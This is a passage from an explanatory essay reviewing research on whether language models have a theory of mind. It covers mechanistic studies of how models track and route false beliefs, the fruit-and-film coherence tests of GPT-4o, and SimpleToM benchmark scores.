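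The labels also develop early. Zhou found that a seven-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model already organised its activations by order of mention after training on 42 billion tokens, before it could answer such questions reliably. Rivière and colleagues found that a model of the same family and size needed far more training text before it improved on the example about David's wine. The tasks differ, but the gap suggests that a model needs more than order labels to answer questions about false beliefs.

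None of this rules out a theory of mind, since people presumably also use general memory to keep track of Maxi and his mother. The case for a step specific to mindreading therefore rests on the visibility lookback, and a few changes to the story would test it. If Carla *tells* Bob what she put in the cup, the model should attribute the same belief to Bob, perhaps through the same lookback. If Bob instead orders whatever Carla orders, and the question is what he will drink, the answer still depends on a relation between them, but not on what he believes. If the model used the same lookback in both stories, that lookback would be a general way of passing information from one character to another.

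The visibility step may also not generalize well. Prakash and colleagues tried stories with three characters, and none of the larger models they tested consistently answered correctly when the text specified who could see whom, although they succeeded when the text left this out. Because the swap experiments used only questions that a model answered correctly, they cannot show what goes wrong in these stories, or whether the same mechanism produces the occasional errors with two characters.

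Models might need another method for longer stories, even when they don't have to track who sees what. Zhou reports that Gur-Arieh and colleagues found that retrieval by order becomes unreliable in the middle of long lists, where models rely more on the words themselves.

### How much of Maxi's theory this covers

Set against the four principles that predicted Maxi's search, the mechanism covers some of the route to a belief and none of the route from belief to action:

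| Principle | What the mechanism provides |
|---|---|
| Perception | A character believes what they did themselves, or what the text states they could observe. Prakash and colleagues did not test hearing about an event. |
| Ignorance | The character's labels do not match the drink, and the model answers "unknown". |
| Persistence | CausalToM does not test this, because no container's contents change. |
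| Action | Nothing. The characters have no relevant desires, and no question asks what they will do. |

The procedure that Prakash and colleagues wrote out only partly explains the entry for Ignorance. A failed match retrieves nothing, and no further step produces the word "unknown". The model must have some way of turning a failed match into that answer, perhaps by following the instructions. Perception is also easier here than in the story of Sam's transparent bag, because the text states that Bob can observe Carla.

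Steele and colleagues have evidence that bears on Persistence, though it comes only from a model's answers. They gave GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, stories in which a character believed an object was one colour and someone then painted it another. The model gave the new colour as the character's belief in 91% of cases when the character saw the painting, and the old colour in 84% of cases when the character didn't. This is the right pattern, but nobody has traced it to a lookback.

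*Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (Tang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) suggests that the mechanism may have trouble when a situation changes. The models read descriptions of numbered boxes, followed by instructions to put in, remove or move objects. They used a lookback-like process to link a new object to its box, but they did not keep a running record of every box. They gathered the relevant information only when a question named one. If the same is true of beliefs, researchers should not expect to find an up-to-date record of what Maxi believes at each point in the story. They might find only the information the model uses to work out his belief when asked.

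The models had particular trouble with removal, because they marked the object as gone without properly recording which box it had left. Tang and colleagues told models to remove a hat from box 0 when the hat was in box 3, which should have had no effect. When asked what box 3 contained, a model with 13 billion weights wrongly left out the hat in 84% of such cases, and one with 70 billion did so in 49%. Maxi's story needs a more careful record, because when his mother takes the chocolate out of cupboard X, the model must register that it has gone and also that Maxi still believes it is there.

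## Whether belief has a representation of its own

Suppose that before he goes out, Maxi photographs the open cupboard X with the chocolate inside, and his mother then moves the chocolate to Y. The photograph still shows the chocolate in X, which is also where Maxi thinks it is. To say where the chocolate is in the photograph, or where Maxi thinks it is, one has to set aside where it is now. The psychologist Deborah Zaitchik published a test of this kind, called a *false-photograph task*, in 1990. Researchers often compare it with the false-belief task because the two stories have nearly the same structure, but only the false-belief story is about a mind.

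A system that can keep two versions of events apart can answer both questions. A concept of belief requires more, because Maxi's belief and his photograph have different causes and effects. If he watches the move through a glass door, his belief changes but the photograph doesn't. If he misses the move and wants the chocolate, his belief leads him to cupboard X, while the photograph leads people there only if they look at it and believe what it shows. If a language model has a theory of mind, some part of its computation should process beliefs differently from photographs.

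### Anna's cup

Steele and colleagues studied how models internally distinguish a belief from the facts. Their main example is "Anna believes the cup is blue. In reality the cup is red." After a few worked examples, a capable model completes "Anna thinks the cup is" with "blue" and "In fact the cup is" with "red". They ran most of these experiments on Qwen, Mistral and OLMo 2 models with 7 or 14 billion parameters.

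Steele and colleagues used Distributed Alignment Search, which looks for a small set of directions in a model's activations that control a particular answer. To test a set, researchers copy the activations along those directions from one text into another and leave the rest unchanged. For example, they might copy from a text in which Anna believes the cup is red into one in which she believes it is blue. If the model then answers "red", those directions carry the colour. Steele and colleagues call such directions a *value slot*.

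Some of their texts state what a character believes, while others leave the model to infer it from what the character saw. The researchers found one set of directions for stated beliefs and another for inferred beliefs, then tried each set on the other kind of text. A score of 0 means the directions worked no better than random ones, and 1 means they worked as well as on their own kind of text. In models without further training, the scores ranged from 0.74 to 0.97. The two kinds of belief therefore largely share a slot, although only inferred beliefs change when the character sees a different painter. In a Qwen model further trained to follow instructions, the directions for inferred beliefs still scored 0.89 on stated ones, but the directions for stated beliefs scored only 0.47 on inferred ones.

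Theory-theory predicts this kind of sharing because a belief should have the same effects however someone came to hold it. For example, Maxi will go to Y whether he saw the chocolate there or his sister told him over the phone that it was there.

The slot is not specific to belief, however. Directions that controlled answers about Anna's belief also controlled answers about the real colour, and vice versa, with 87% to 95% of their usual effect. The slot is therefore a format that the model uses in more than one place. The model appears to record the colour Anna believes at the word "blue" and the real colour at the word "red", and it encodes both in the same way.

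This may be less surprising than it sounds, because the right answer is always a colour that appears in the text. The slot could be little more than a record of which colour word appeared, which would explain why the same directions work for stated beliefs, inferred beliefs and facts. Steele and colleagues got similar results with materials instead of colours, but the materials were also words in the text.

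### A switch between belief and reality

The separation between belief and reality shows up at the end of the prompt, where the model chooses which colour to report. If the question is simply "The cup is", the models usually complete it with the real colour, red. Steele and colleagues took a second text that attributed a belief about a different object in a different colour, such as "Ben believes the box is green". They copied activations from it, along a few directions, to the end of the prompt about Anna's cup. The answer should depend on what those activations carry:

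| If the copied activations carry | "The cup is" should continue with |
|---|---|
| nothing relevant | red |
| the colour in the second text | green |
| a choice of belief over reality | blue |

The models always answered "blue" rather than "green". Copying from a text about a fact had the opposite effect, so that "Anna thinks the cup is" continued with "red". Steele and colleagues call the directions that make this choice a *router*. The directions that switched an answer to belief had at most 28% of the proper effect when used to switch one to reality, and vice versa. The model therefore seems to have two routers instead of one with two settings.

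A search through many directions can find some that change an answer even though the model does not normally use them. To rule this out, the researchers removed the router's directions while the models answered ordinary prompts. In OLMo 2, accuracy fell from 96% to 0% on questions about belief and from 100% to 2% on questions about reality. Removing random directions made almost no difference.

Directions found with "believes" also worked with "reckons" and "is convinced" in the one model the researchers checked, so the belief router does not depend on one verb. They also have preliminary results for beliefs about beliefs. For "Anna thinks Ben thinks the cup is", one model used the same slot as for a simple belief, and another used a separate router. A theory of mind could well be built this way, with one format for what people believe and separate mechanisms for selecting whose view a question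 is about.

But these experiments test only part of the difference between Maxi's belief and his photograph. The researchers note that their sentences do not test whether models can predict actions from beliefs, so the router could be a general mechanism for selecting an alternative to reality.

### Paintings, dreams and yesterday

A companion paper, *One mechanism for many mental spaces* (Steele, Wen and Han, 2026), supports that suspicion. It compares belief with eight other contexts in which a thing can differ from how it really is now: paintings, dreams, films, the past, yesterday, hypothetical situations, possibilities and reported speech. A typical text gives a cup one colour in reality and another in a painting, then mentions the cup again. The linguist Gilles Fauconnier held that phrases such as "in the painting" and "Alice believes" all work the same way, by opening a separate "mental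 space" where the cup can have a different colour. Formal semanticists, who use logic to study meaning, treat these phrases as different in kind because they support different inferences.

The researchers used three models with about three billion weights each. They found directions that controlled the answer in one context, such as a hypothetical situation, and applied them unchanged in others, such as belief. On a scale from 0 for random directions to 1 for full control, the average scores were 0.73 for Qwen, 0.89 for Pythia and 0.71 for Falcon. They had decided in advance that a score of 0.7 would count as evidence of a single shared mechanism. Qwen and Falcon passed narrowly, and each scored below 0.7 in at least one of three runs.

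Belief was no more separate from hypothetical situations than other kinds of context were from one another. Painting stood out because directions found with paintings worked less well in other contexts, so if any context has its own format in these small models, it is painting.

The contexts also differ, though. The researchers computed a direction from reality to each alternative context, and one shared component accounted for about 40% of the variation among these directions. Much of the rest was specific to particular contexts. Belief and reported speech resembled each other, as did the past and yesterday. Models that answer correctly when a text contains both a belief and a painting must also have some way to tell them apart. GPT-4o, for example, kept eight such contexts apart. The shared directions may select "not reality" while other activations determine which alternative the question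 is about. Steele and colleagues leave open whether two such alternatives have separate routers.

Their sentences also leave out an inference that distinguishes belief from most of the other contexts. Suppose the cup is Ben's birthday present. If the cup was blue yesterday, then Ben's birthday present was blue yesterday. But Anna can believe that the cup is blue without believing that Ben's birthday present is blue, because she may not know that the cup is his present. Philosophers call this feature of belief *referential opacity*, and the researchers acknowledge that they did not test it. The sentences they did use describe a cup's colour in a belief, in a painting or yesterday, and a model with a full concept of belief could reasonably use the same machinery for all these contexts.

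### Belief against an out-of-date timetable

Neuroscientists look for the parts of the brain that people use to think about minds by comparing brain activity during two kinds of story. One kind is about false beliefs, and the other is about false photographs (pictures that are out of date). Looking for regions that are more active during the false-belief stories should exclude activity that both kinds produce, such as that from reading and remembering an earlier situation. Researchers have applied this method, called a *localizer*, to language models. They find the units (individual activations) that respond differently to the two kinds of story, set them to zero, and measure which abilities get worse.

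In *Evaluating Contrast Localizer for Identifying Causal Units in Social & Mathematical Tasks*, Jamaa, AlKhamissi and colleagues (2025) tried this on eleven language models with ten stories of each kind. Disabling the 1% of units that the comparison ranked highest for belief did no more damage to performance on three tests of false-belief reasoning than disabling randomly chosen units or the lowest-ranked ones. Units found by comparing hard arithmetic with easy arithmetic mattered more for these tests than the supposed belief units did.

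Ten stories may be too few to distinguish belief from accidental differences in wording. Tsvilodub, Klumpp and colleagues (2026), in *On Emergent Social World Models*, used 1,400 items, which GPT-5 had generated from the materials of earlier brain studies. They divided these into four groups:

- The first covers false beliefs and desires. In one of its control stories, a transit agency changes the departure time of a bus after printing the schedule, and the question is when the bus leaves according to the printed schedule.
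- The second is about communication, and the model has to judge whether a remark is literal, ironic, deceitful or meaningless.
- The third uses economic games. Nora means to offer Ben half of 20 euros, but a glitch records her offer as 1 euro and Ben angrily rejects it. The target question is what Ben believes about Nora, and the control question is how much money he ends up with.
- The fourth concerns moral intent, meaning people's responsibility for their decisions.

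The games allow an especially close comparison because the target and the control share the same story, so any difference in a unit's response must come from the question and its answer options.

For each group, the researchers ran a statistical test on every unit and selected those with the largest differences between target and control items, up to 1% of all units. They disabled the selected units in 20 models and retested the models on mindreading and on *pragmatics*, the understanding of what people mean beyond their literal words. For comparison, they disabled an equal number of units that had shown little difference between the two kinds of item.

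Averaged over all the models and groups, disabling the selected units lowered mindreading performance by 0.25 on the scale of the statistical analysis, which was 0.06 more than disabling the control units did. Pragmatics performance fell by 0.30, which was 0.07 more than with the control units. These differences were statistically reliable, but roughly three-quarters of each drop also occurred when the researchers disabled the control units, which had no apparent connection to mental states. The results therefore support some sharing between mindreading and pragmatics, as Tsvilodub and colleagues conclude, but not a compact module for either.

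The evidence that belief, desire, irony, deception and moral intent share units is weaker. Disabling the units found with the belief-and-desire stories and the games did clearly more damage than disabling control units. Disabling those found with the irony and deception stories did not, which Tsvilodub and colleagues find puzzling. If one set of units handled every kind of mental state, disabling the units for irony should also have impaired answers about belief. However, the irony and deception items asked the model to classify a remark, whereas the others asked it to complete a sentence. The units found with the irony and deception stories may therefore respond to classification instead of intentions.

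They do report that two methods of choosing units agreed on about half of the units for the belief-and-desire stories and two-thirds for communication. These figures measure how much the choice of units depends on the statistics, not how belief compares with irony. The stricter method gives a hint that belief and desire share units, because it is meant to keep only units that distinguish each kind of target story from every kind of control, including out-of-date pictures. But its selections were less stable when the researchers checked them on held-out stories.

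Even the units that distinguish a false belief from an outdated bus schedule are not specific to reasoning about minds. Disabling them impaired the models' ability to track objects moving between boxes, which Maxi's story also requires, about as much as it impaired mindreading.

### A belief head and a few important weights

One recent experiment seems to have found a component for belief alone. *Mechanist* (Wang, Fang and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI system that proposes explanations of how models work and tests them by experiment. In one example, a model reads that James believes the 2026 World Cup final is in Los Angeles, when it is really in New Jersey. The model then has to report either what James believes or where the final is.

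The system traced the two answers to different attention heads in Pythia-1B, a small model with a billion weights. Disabling one head lowered accuracy on questions about beliefs from 86% to 34%, while accuracy on the facts was still 71%. Disabling three other heads lowered accuracy on the facts from 78% to 21% and raised accuracy on beliefs to 100%. Disabling random heads changed little.

These heads may distinguish copying from recall rather than belief from reality. The text states what James believes, so the model can answer by repeating "Los Angeles". It does not state where the final really is, so the model has to recall this from training and avoid repeating the text. The order of learning fits this explanation. After 2,000 of its 143,000 training steps, Pythia-1B could already report stated beliefs well, but it learned to answer correctly about reality later and more gradually. Children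 develop in the opposite order. Pythia models also never rose above chance on the stories about David's wine, where they had to infer the belief. Researchers could test this explanation by replacing James with an old leaflet that gives the venue as Los Angeles. If the same head mattered as much for questions about the leaflet as for questions about James, it would not be a belief head.

A 2025 study in *npj Artificial Intelligence*, *How large language models encode theory-of-mind*, looked for the relevant weights instead. Steele and colleagues report that it identified sparse patterns of weights, and that disturbing them makes models' answers about mental states worse. According to the university's account in Stevens News, the models' social reasoning depended strongly on how they represent word positions, especially through rotary positional encoding. Denghui Zhang, one of the researchers,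 concludes that models use "built-in patterns for tracking positions and relationships between words" to make social inferences.

This is a plausible account of part of the process. To answer what Carla put in the cup, a model needs an attention head to locate the right earlier word, and positional information helps the head do so. But a head also has to locate the right word when the model reports what a photograph shows. A small set of weights can therefore be essential for answers about belief without being specific to belief. To show that the weights serve mindreading in particular, researchers would need to find that disturbing them spoils answers about Maxi's belief but not answers about his photograph.

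### Whether sharing counts against a theory

Most of this evidence suggests that models handle belief with mechanisms that also serve other purposes. A sceptic could conclude that the models have no concept of belief, only a way of recording that something is blue in one version of events and red in another.

The conclusion does not follow from the shared encoding alone. Evans's speaker uses one state to understand a name in every sentence that contains it. Similarly, a model that encodes "blue" the same way whether Anna believes something is blue or a painter depicts it as blue does not need to learn about blue separately for each context. People presumably use the same idea of blue for beliefs and paintings too. On Lewis's account, a state counts as a belief because of its connections with perception, desire and action. A theory of belief has to represent those connections, and it can do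 so however it encodes the colour of a cup.

The part that is specific to belief may also be small. *Theories of Mind as Domain-Specific Languages of Thought* (2026) treats a theory of mind as a programming language for describing people. A construct called "thinks" lets a programmer specify which bar Zoe believes Ali has chosen, even if she is wrong. Without one rule of its syntax, the language can still describe many situations, but it can no longer represent false beliefs or beliefs that are true by accident. The paper uses this reduced language as a model of three-year-olds, on the assumption that they fail false-belief tasks because they cannot represent false beliefs. The two languages are almost the same, so a comparison that reported only their overall similarity would miss the rule that separates them.

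The sceptic has a stronger case in asking for evidence of the connections. Steele and colleagues have shown one of them, from what a character sees to what the character believes, at least in the models' answers. They have not tested the connection from belief to action, and an experiment in their companion paper gives some reason to doubt it. The researchers gave a model a text about a coloured object and a rule for sorting blue and green things to Anna and red and brown things to Ben. They looked for directions that controlled the colour the model reported, and for directions that controlled the recipient it named.

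| Directions changed | Reported colour changed | Recipient changed |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen, for the colour | 100% | 0% |
| Qwen, for the recipient | 32% | 100% |
| Falcon, for the colour | 100% | 49% |
| Falcon, for the recipient | 29% | 100% |

The researchers could make Qwen report a different colour without affecting its answer about who received the object. If beliefs worked the same way, researchers could change a model's answer about where Maxi *thinks* the chocolate is without changing its prediction of where he will look. By the Evans-Davies criterion, that would count against the model having a single state for Maxi's belief.

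The result may depend on where the researchers intervened. They generally changed Qwen's activations at layer 34 of 36, and by then the model could already have made separate copies of the colour for the two answers. They changed Falcon's at layer 13 of 22, where a change to the colour affected the recipient about half the time. Changes at an earlier layer might affect both answers in Qwen as well. The experiment also used only small models and a single rule, and it didn't involve anyone's beliefs.

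A version of the bus schedule story could test the connection directly. Suppose Anna believes the last bus leaves at nine, an old timetable on her wall that she hasn't read lists eight, and the bus really leaves at ten. A model may well record all three times in the same format. If it has a concept of belief, changing its record of Anna's belief should change its prediction of when she will go to the stop, but changing its record of the timetable should have no effect until she reads and trusts the timetable in the story. If both changes affected the prediction equally, the model would be keeping the two records separate without treating either as a belief.

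## One set of principles tested in two matched worlds

Someone who can work out why Maxi goes to the old cupboard should also be able to predict which film a stranger will choose, given what the stranger likes and thinks is showing. Muchovej and colleagues tested whether GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in May 2024, can generalize in this way. They wrote two sets of questions with the same logical structure, one about fruit and one about films. They compared the model's answers but did not examine its activations. Their test is still more demanding than most question-and-answer tests, because the model's predictions and explanations have to be consistent with each other, whether or not they resemble a person's.

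### Fruit and films

In *ContainerWorld*, John is standing in the corner of a large room, with a closed box within reach and a covered basket in the opposite corner, about fifty steps away. Each holds apples, oranges or both. John can't see inside, but he has a belief about what each one holds. He likes both fruits or only one of them, and he wants a single piece. Which container will he take it from?

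In *MovieWorld*, Alex is at a foreign film festival and knows little of the local language. One film starts in 5 minutes and another in 90. Each lasts two hours, so he can see only one. Each is an action film, a romance or an action-romance, and Alex has a belief about each film's genre. He likes action, romance or both.

Every question about John has a counterpart about Alex:

| ContainerWorld | MovieWorld |
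|---|---|
| apples, oranges | action, romance |
| the box within reach | the film in 5 minutes |
| the basket fifty steps away | the film in 90 minutes |
| the effort of walking | the time spent waiting |

Each world has 243 questions, one for every combination of nine possible pairs of beliefs, three sets of likes and dislikes, and nine possible states of the world (9 × 3 × 9). The prompts state both what the containers really hold and what John believes. The two agree completely in only 27 questions, so at least one of John's beliefs is wrong or incomplete in the other 216.

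Suppose, using invented numbers, that a character values something he likes at 10 and something he dislikes at 0, and that crossing the room or waiting subtracts 2. John likes apples but not oranges, and believes that the box holds oranges and the basket across the room holds apples. The box is worth 0 to him and the basket 10 − 2 = 8, so we predict that he will cross the room. Alex likes action but not romance, and believes that the first film is a romance and the later one an action film. The first is worth 0 to him and the later one 8, so we predict that he will wait. Both predictions use the Action principle from Maxi's story, with a penalty added for distance or delay.

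If John believed the box held both fruits, he would take an apple from it, because 10 is more than 8. So the far option is right only if the character believes that the near one has nothing he likes and the far one has something he likes. This is true of 36 questions in each world. In the other 207, or 85%, he should choose the near option.

### When GPT-4o sends John across the room

Muchovej and colleagues wrote a set of rules, called HumanToM, that combines beliefs, desires and costs in this way, along with simpler sets that leave some of them out. They put every question to GPT-4o, which had to answer in a fixed format without writing out any reasoning, and recorded the probability it gave to each option. In a 2025 draft of the paper, Muchovej and colleagues give these figures for how often the model's answers agreed with each set of rules:

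| Rules that use | ContainerWorld | MovieWorld |
|---|---|---|
| beliefs, desires and costs (HumanToM) | 87% | 60% |
| desires and costs | 66% | 49% |
| costs only | 74% | 45% |
| beliefs and desires | 28% | 25% |

Rules that used only beliefs or only desires matched none of the answers, presumably because they don't favor either option.

HumanToM fits best in both worlds, and Muchovej and colleagues conclude from ContainerWorld that GPT-4o may have a coherent theory of mind. GPT-4o agreed with HumanToM on 212 questions (87%). That is not impressive on its own, because answering "box" every time would match HumanToM on only five fewer questions (85%).

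The other figures in the table make its performance look better. The costs-only rule always answers "box" and agreed with GPT-4o on 180 questions, so GPT-4o must have answered "basket" 63 times. (This assumes that the researchers counted the more probable option as the model's answer.) Suppose that x of those 63 answers were among the 36 questions where HumanToM also answers "basket". The two then agreed on x of those 36 questions and on 207 − (63 − x) of the others:

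x + 207 − (63 − x) = 212, so x = 34

The same calculation for MovieWorld gives 36.

| | Far option chosen when HumanToM also chose it (36 questions) | Far option chosen when HumanToM chose the near one (207 questions) |
|---|---|---|
| ContainerWorld | 34 | 29 |
| MovieWorld | 36 | 97 |

Someone who always answered "box" would get none of the 36 cases right. John's belief is wrong or incomplete in 32 of them, so GPT-4o predicted the right action from a wrong or incomplete belief at least 30 times. This is much better evidence of coherence than the overall 87%. In nearly all its errors, GPT-4o predicted that a character would go to the far option when he had no need to.

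### From fruit to films

If one theory produced both sets of answers, GPT-4o's answers about John should predict its answers about Alex. Muchovej and colleagues measured this with the correlation, r, which is 1 if the probabilities in one world rise in a straight line with those in the other, and 0 if they have no linear relation. They also asked the model to infer from a character's actions what he believes, what he likes, or both.

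| What the model had to work out | r | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| the character's action | .48 | .41 to .56 |
| his beliefs | .78 | .68 to .85 |
| his desires | .18 | .09 to .27 |
| his beliefs and desires together | .39 | .20 to .57 |

They had expected correlations at or near 1 if GPT-4o were using an abstract theory. They accept that its inferences about beliefs might come from something abstract, but conclude that overall GPT-4o has no abstract representation of mental states.

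The correlation for actions is weaker evidence against the model than it looks. GPT-4o chose the far option 63 times for John and 133 times for Alex, so at least 70 of its answers had to differ between the two. If its probabilities were all close to 0 or 1, the correlation could not have exceeded about .54, even if Alex had waited in every case where John crossed the room. A correlation of .48 would then be compatible with a model that uses beliefs and desires in nearly the same way in both worlds but gives waiting less weight than walking. If more of the probabilities were in between, the limit would be higher and .48 would be stronger evidence against the model. The researchers have released their data, so others could check this answer by answer.

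Muchovej and colleagues also think that the change from effort to time explains why GPT-4o agreed less with HumanToM about films, but they take the drop as a sign of fragility. However, a theory of mind doesn't specify how unpleasant waiting is. That comes from general knowledge, as did the fact that Sam could see through her transparent bag. It is odd for a model to treat an extra 85 minutes as less of a burden than fifty steps, although someone at a festival may care more about seeing the right film than about seeing one soon.

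The two worlds also don't match as closely as the researchers intended. John can take an apple from a box of mixed fruit and leave the oranges. Alex can't watch only the action half of an action-romance, so if he dislikes romance he might sensibly wait for a pure action film. If he likes both genres, he might wait for a film that combines them, whereas John gets only one piece of fruit either way. HumanToM treats the two cases alike, so these answers would count as errors. They could account for up to 36 of the 97 questions on which GPT-4o predicted that Alex would wait and HumanToM predicted that he wouldn't.

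The wording of the questions may also have contributed. In an earlier version of the study, *Large Language Models Show No Coherence Across Different Theory of Mind Tasks*, Muchovej, Lee and colleagues (2025) asked which container John *would* take fruit from but which screening Alex *should* go to. Several of that version's MovieWorld scores reappear in the later draft, so the wording probably stayed the same. What Alex should do may depend on which film is really the romance, which the prompt states. Suppose a predictor had him wait whenever either his beliefs or the true genres made the later film more attractive, counting mixed films as above. It would have him wait 122 times, compared with GPT-4o's 133, although similar totals do not show that these were the same questions.

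The real state of the world also complicates the strongest result, the correlation of .78 for beliefs. When GPT-4o has to infer what John believes, the prompt states his desires, his action and what is really in the containers. A model that treated John's beliefs as true would give matching answers in both worlds without using his action. Part of the correlation may therefore come from ignoring the difference between belief and reality, an error similar to the one three-year-olds make about Maxi.

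The correlation of .18 for desires may not count against a single theory, because John's choice often reveals little about what he likes. If he takes fruit from a box that he thinks is full of apples, he may or may not like oranges. The model then has to rely on what people generally like, and it could reasonably treat tastes in romance films as more varied than tastes in oranges. A person who applied the same theory in both worlds might also give poorly matched answers.

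### Running the predictions backwards

A theory that predicts actions from mental states can also be used to infer mental states from actions. Suppose John likes apples but not oranges, believes that the basket holds apples, and walks to the basket. What does he think is in the box? A predictor can answer by *Bayesian inversion*, which asks how strongly it would have expected this action from each possible belief:

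P(belief given action) = P(action given belief) × P(belief) ÷ the sum of the same product over all the possible beliefs

In this example, again with invented numbers, the predictor considers all three beliefs equally likely before it knows what John does:

| John believes the box holds | Probability that he walks to the basket | Probability of the belief, given that he did |
|---|---|---|
| apples | 0.05 | 0.05 ÷ 1.05 = 4.8% |
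| both | 0.10 | 0.10 ÷ 1.05 = 9.5% |
| oranges | 0.90 | 0.90 ÷ 1.05 = 85.7% |

If the same predictor answered a direct question with "John probably thinks the box is full of apples," its explanation would conflict with its predictions.

Muchovej and colleagues inverted GPT-4o's predictions in this way and compared the results with its direct answers. In ContainerWorld, they found no positive correlation. In MovieWorld, the correlation was .03 for beliefs, .57 for desires and .13 for the two together. The MovieWorld figures come from a short version of the study in *ToM4AI 2025*, a collection of workshop papers (Alon, Barnby and colleagues, 2025).

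This strict check can turn tiny differences into large ones. Suppose John believes that both containers hold apples. Whatever he likes, he has no reason to walk to the basket. GPT-4o might give that walk a probability of 0.001 if he likes only apples and 0.0001 if he likes both fruits. In practice, both mean that he will stay where he is. But if he does walk to the basket, and these two sets of desires are the only candidates and equally likely beforehand, inversion makes the first 91% probable and the second 9%. The method treats the probability of a word as the model's degree of confidence, but for very unlikely words that probability may be little more than noise. The researchers also acknowledge that their method overestimated the probability of "dislikes", because GPT-4o processes it as two pieces, though they doubt this affected the results much.

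They therefore added a more lenient check. They took the mental state that GPT-4o had inferred from an action, gave it back to the model as a fact and asked for a prediction. The inference passed if the model predicted the original action. For example, if GPT-4o inferred from John's walk that he thinks the box holds oranges, it should predict from that belief that he will walk to the basket. The 2025 draft gives these pass rates:

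| | Beliefs | Desires | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| ContainerWorld | 78% | 58% | 56% |
| MovieWorld | 81% | 83% | 89% |

A model that ignored the action when inferring mental states would still pass about half the time, because each set of circumstances appears with both actions and the same inference can lead to only one of them. GPT-4o's inferences about John's desires do little better than this. Its inferences about beliefs clearly depend on what the character did, so the correlation of .78 cannot come entirely from assuming that beliefs are true. The figures for beliefs and desires together are based on only 18 questions in each world, and GPT-4o passed 10 in one world and 16 in the other.

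In the workshop paper, the researchers described the MovieWorld scores as "striking agreement". In the 2026 version, they counted the same scores as a failure because they fell short of 100%, and concluded that GPT-4o's predictions are "unrelated" to its inferences. "Unrelated" fairly describes most of the strict results, but not inferences that lead back to the right action in 81% to 89% of cases.

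### What the result covers

Muchovej and colleagues did not give these questions to people. HumanToM is a set of rules based on earlier research into how people explain choices, so their finding that GPT-4o approximates human judgments means that it agrees with those rules. They therefore had no evidence that people, who undoubtedly have a theory of mind, would produce correlations near 1. Many people would probably treat a short walk and a long wait differently, and some would expect Alex to wait for the film that combines two genres he likes.

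The study also tested only one version of one model, in November 2024. In their 2025 conference abstract, Muchovej and colleagues drew a conclusion only about GPT-4o. In the 2026 paper, they also expect other models to perform similarly, on the grounds that language models struggle to recover causal models from statistical patterns. Lampinen and colleagues' experiments give some reason to doubt that explanation, and developers have since released much stronger models.

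No one appears to have published a repeat of the two-world test on the *reasoning models* of 2025 and 2026, which work through a question in writing before answering. Repeating it would require a different method, partly because some developers don't reveal the probabilities their models assign to words, which is why the researchers could not test Claude 3.5. A reasoning model has also usually settled on an answer before stating it, so the probability of the final word would be a poor measure of its earlier uncertainty. Researchers could instead ask each question many times and count how often the model gives each answer.

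Other tests of reasoning models give mixed results. *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks* (2026) includes earlier scores for GPT-4o and for o1, one of OpenAI's first reasoning models. On reworded stories about moved objects, o1 at its highest effort setting answered 97% of false-belief questions correctly, while GPT-4o answered 38.5% correctly. But o1 scored only 49% on true beliefs, while GPT-4o scored 80.5%, so some of o1's gain may come from a general preference for the old location. On questions about what explains a person's behaviour, both models identified beliefs more accurately than goals. o1 scored 95% on beliefs and 59% on goals, and GPT-4o scored 75% and 40%.

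In contrast, *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026) found that reasoning models generally did no better than similar models without reasoning, and that more reasoning effort could lower their scores. DeepSeek's R1 did much better on one test when the researchers removed the multiple-choice options. A low score from a reasoning model may therefore partly reflect the format of the question, so results from ContainerWorld, which has two options, also call for caution.

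### Narrow theories, or half of one

The consistency check partly tested whether GPT-4o has a separate narrow theory for each world, and Muchovej and colleagues conclude that it lacks even this. That conclusion seems premature for MovieWorld, given the lenient scores and the correlation of .57 for desires. In ContainerWorld, GPT-4o's predictions are systematic but its inferences about desires hardly fit them, which is not what a narrow theory of fruit-gathering would produce.

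The results may divide more clearly between prediction and explanation than between the fruit and film worlds. GPT-4o answered the 36 questions that depend most on belief and desire almost perfectly in both worlds, and its other predictions differed between the worlds largely in how readily it predicted that the character would go to the far option. Its inferences from actions were much less reliable. It may therefore have a theory that it can use only for prediction, which the Evans-Davies criterion allows. These results cannot establish that it does, because they consist only of answers.

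An experiment in *Towards Machine Theory of Mind with Large Language Model-Augmented Inverse Planning* (Gelpí, Xue and Cunningham, 2025) fits this interpretation. A language model suggested what a person might believe or want and estimated how likely the person's actions would be in each case. A separate program then used Bayes' rule to infer the person's mental state from those estimates. The combination did better than language models alone, including models prompted to reason step by step, and it worked even with small models that usually do badly on such tasks. The small models could apparently make useful estimates of how mental states lead to actions, but used them poorly when they had to infer the mental states on their own.

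A revised two-world test could help determine whether GPT-4o's predictions share a set of principles. It would have the model predict what the character *would* do in both worlds, and replace each action-romance with a cinema where Alex can choose between an action film and a romance starting at the same time. It would also vary the distance and the wait, placing the basket five, fifty or five thousand steps away and starting the later film in ten minutes, ninety minutes or five hours. A model that weighs distance and waiting time against desires should predict the farther basket or later film less often as the distance or wait increases, even if a long wait lowers these predictions less than a long walk does. If distance affected GPT-4o's predictions about John but waiting time didn't affect its predictions about Alex, that would be much stronger evidence for separate theories than a correlation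 of .48.

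## From attributed belief to action, and to the model itself

In folk psychology, beliefs matter because people act on them. A model might correctly name the cupboard where Maxi thinks his chocolate is and still predict that he will go to the other one. Such a model would have principles for how beliefs arise but would not connect them with the Action principle. Knowing what Maxi believes would also help someone else in the story decide whether to tell him that the chocolate was moved. Several studies have tested whether models use the beliefs they attribute in either of these ways.

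### A can of mouldy chips

Gu, Tafjord and colleagues (2024), in *SimpleToM*, had language models write thousands of two-sentence stories and kept the 1,147 that three human checkers all approved. In one, a can of Pringles has mouldy chips in it, and Mary picks up the can in a supermarket and walks to the cashier. Three questions follow:

1. Is Mary likely to be aware that the chips are mouldy? No, because she can't see into the can.
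2. Will she pay for the chips or report the mould? She will pay, because she wants chips and has no reason to think anything is wrong with these.
3. Mary paid for the chips. Was that reasonable? Yes, given what she knew.

The stories avoid words such as "sees" and "notices", so a model has to infer Mary's ignorance from background knowledge about cans and shops. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for some of the 21 models in a later version of the study. Guessing would score 50% on each question.

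| Model | Awareness | Behaviour | Judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 36.5 | 7.6 | 29.1 |
| GPT-4o | 95.6 | 49.5 | 15.3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 97.9 | 67.0 | 24.9 |
| o1-preview | 95.6 | 84.1 | 59.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 97.3 | 73.8 | 65.8 |
| GPT-5 | 98.5 | 64.4 | 40.0 |

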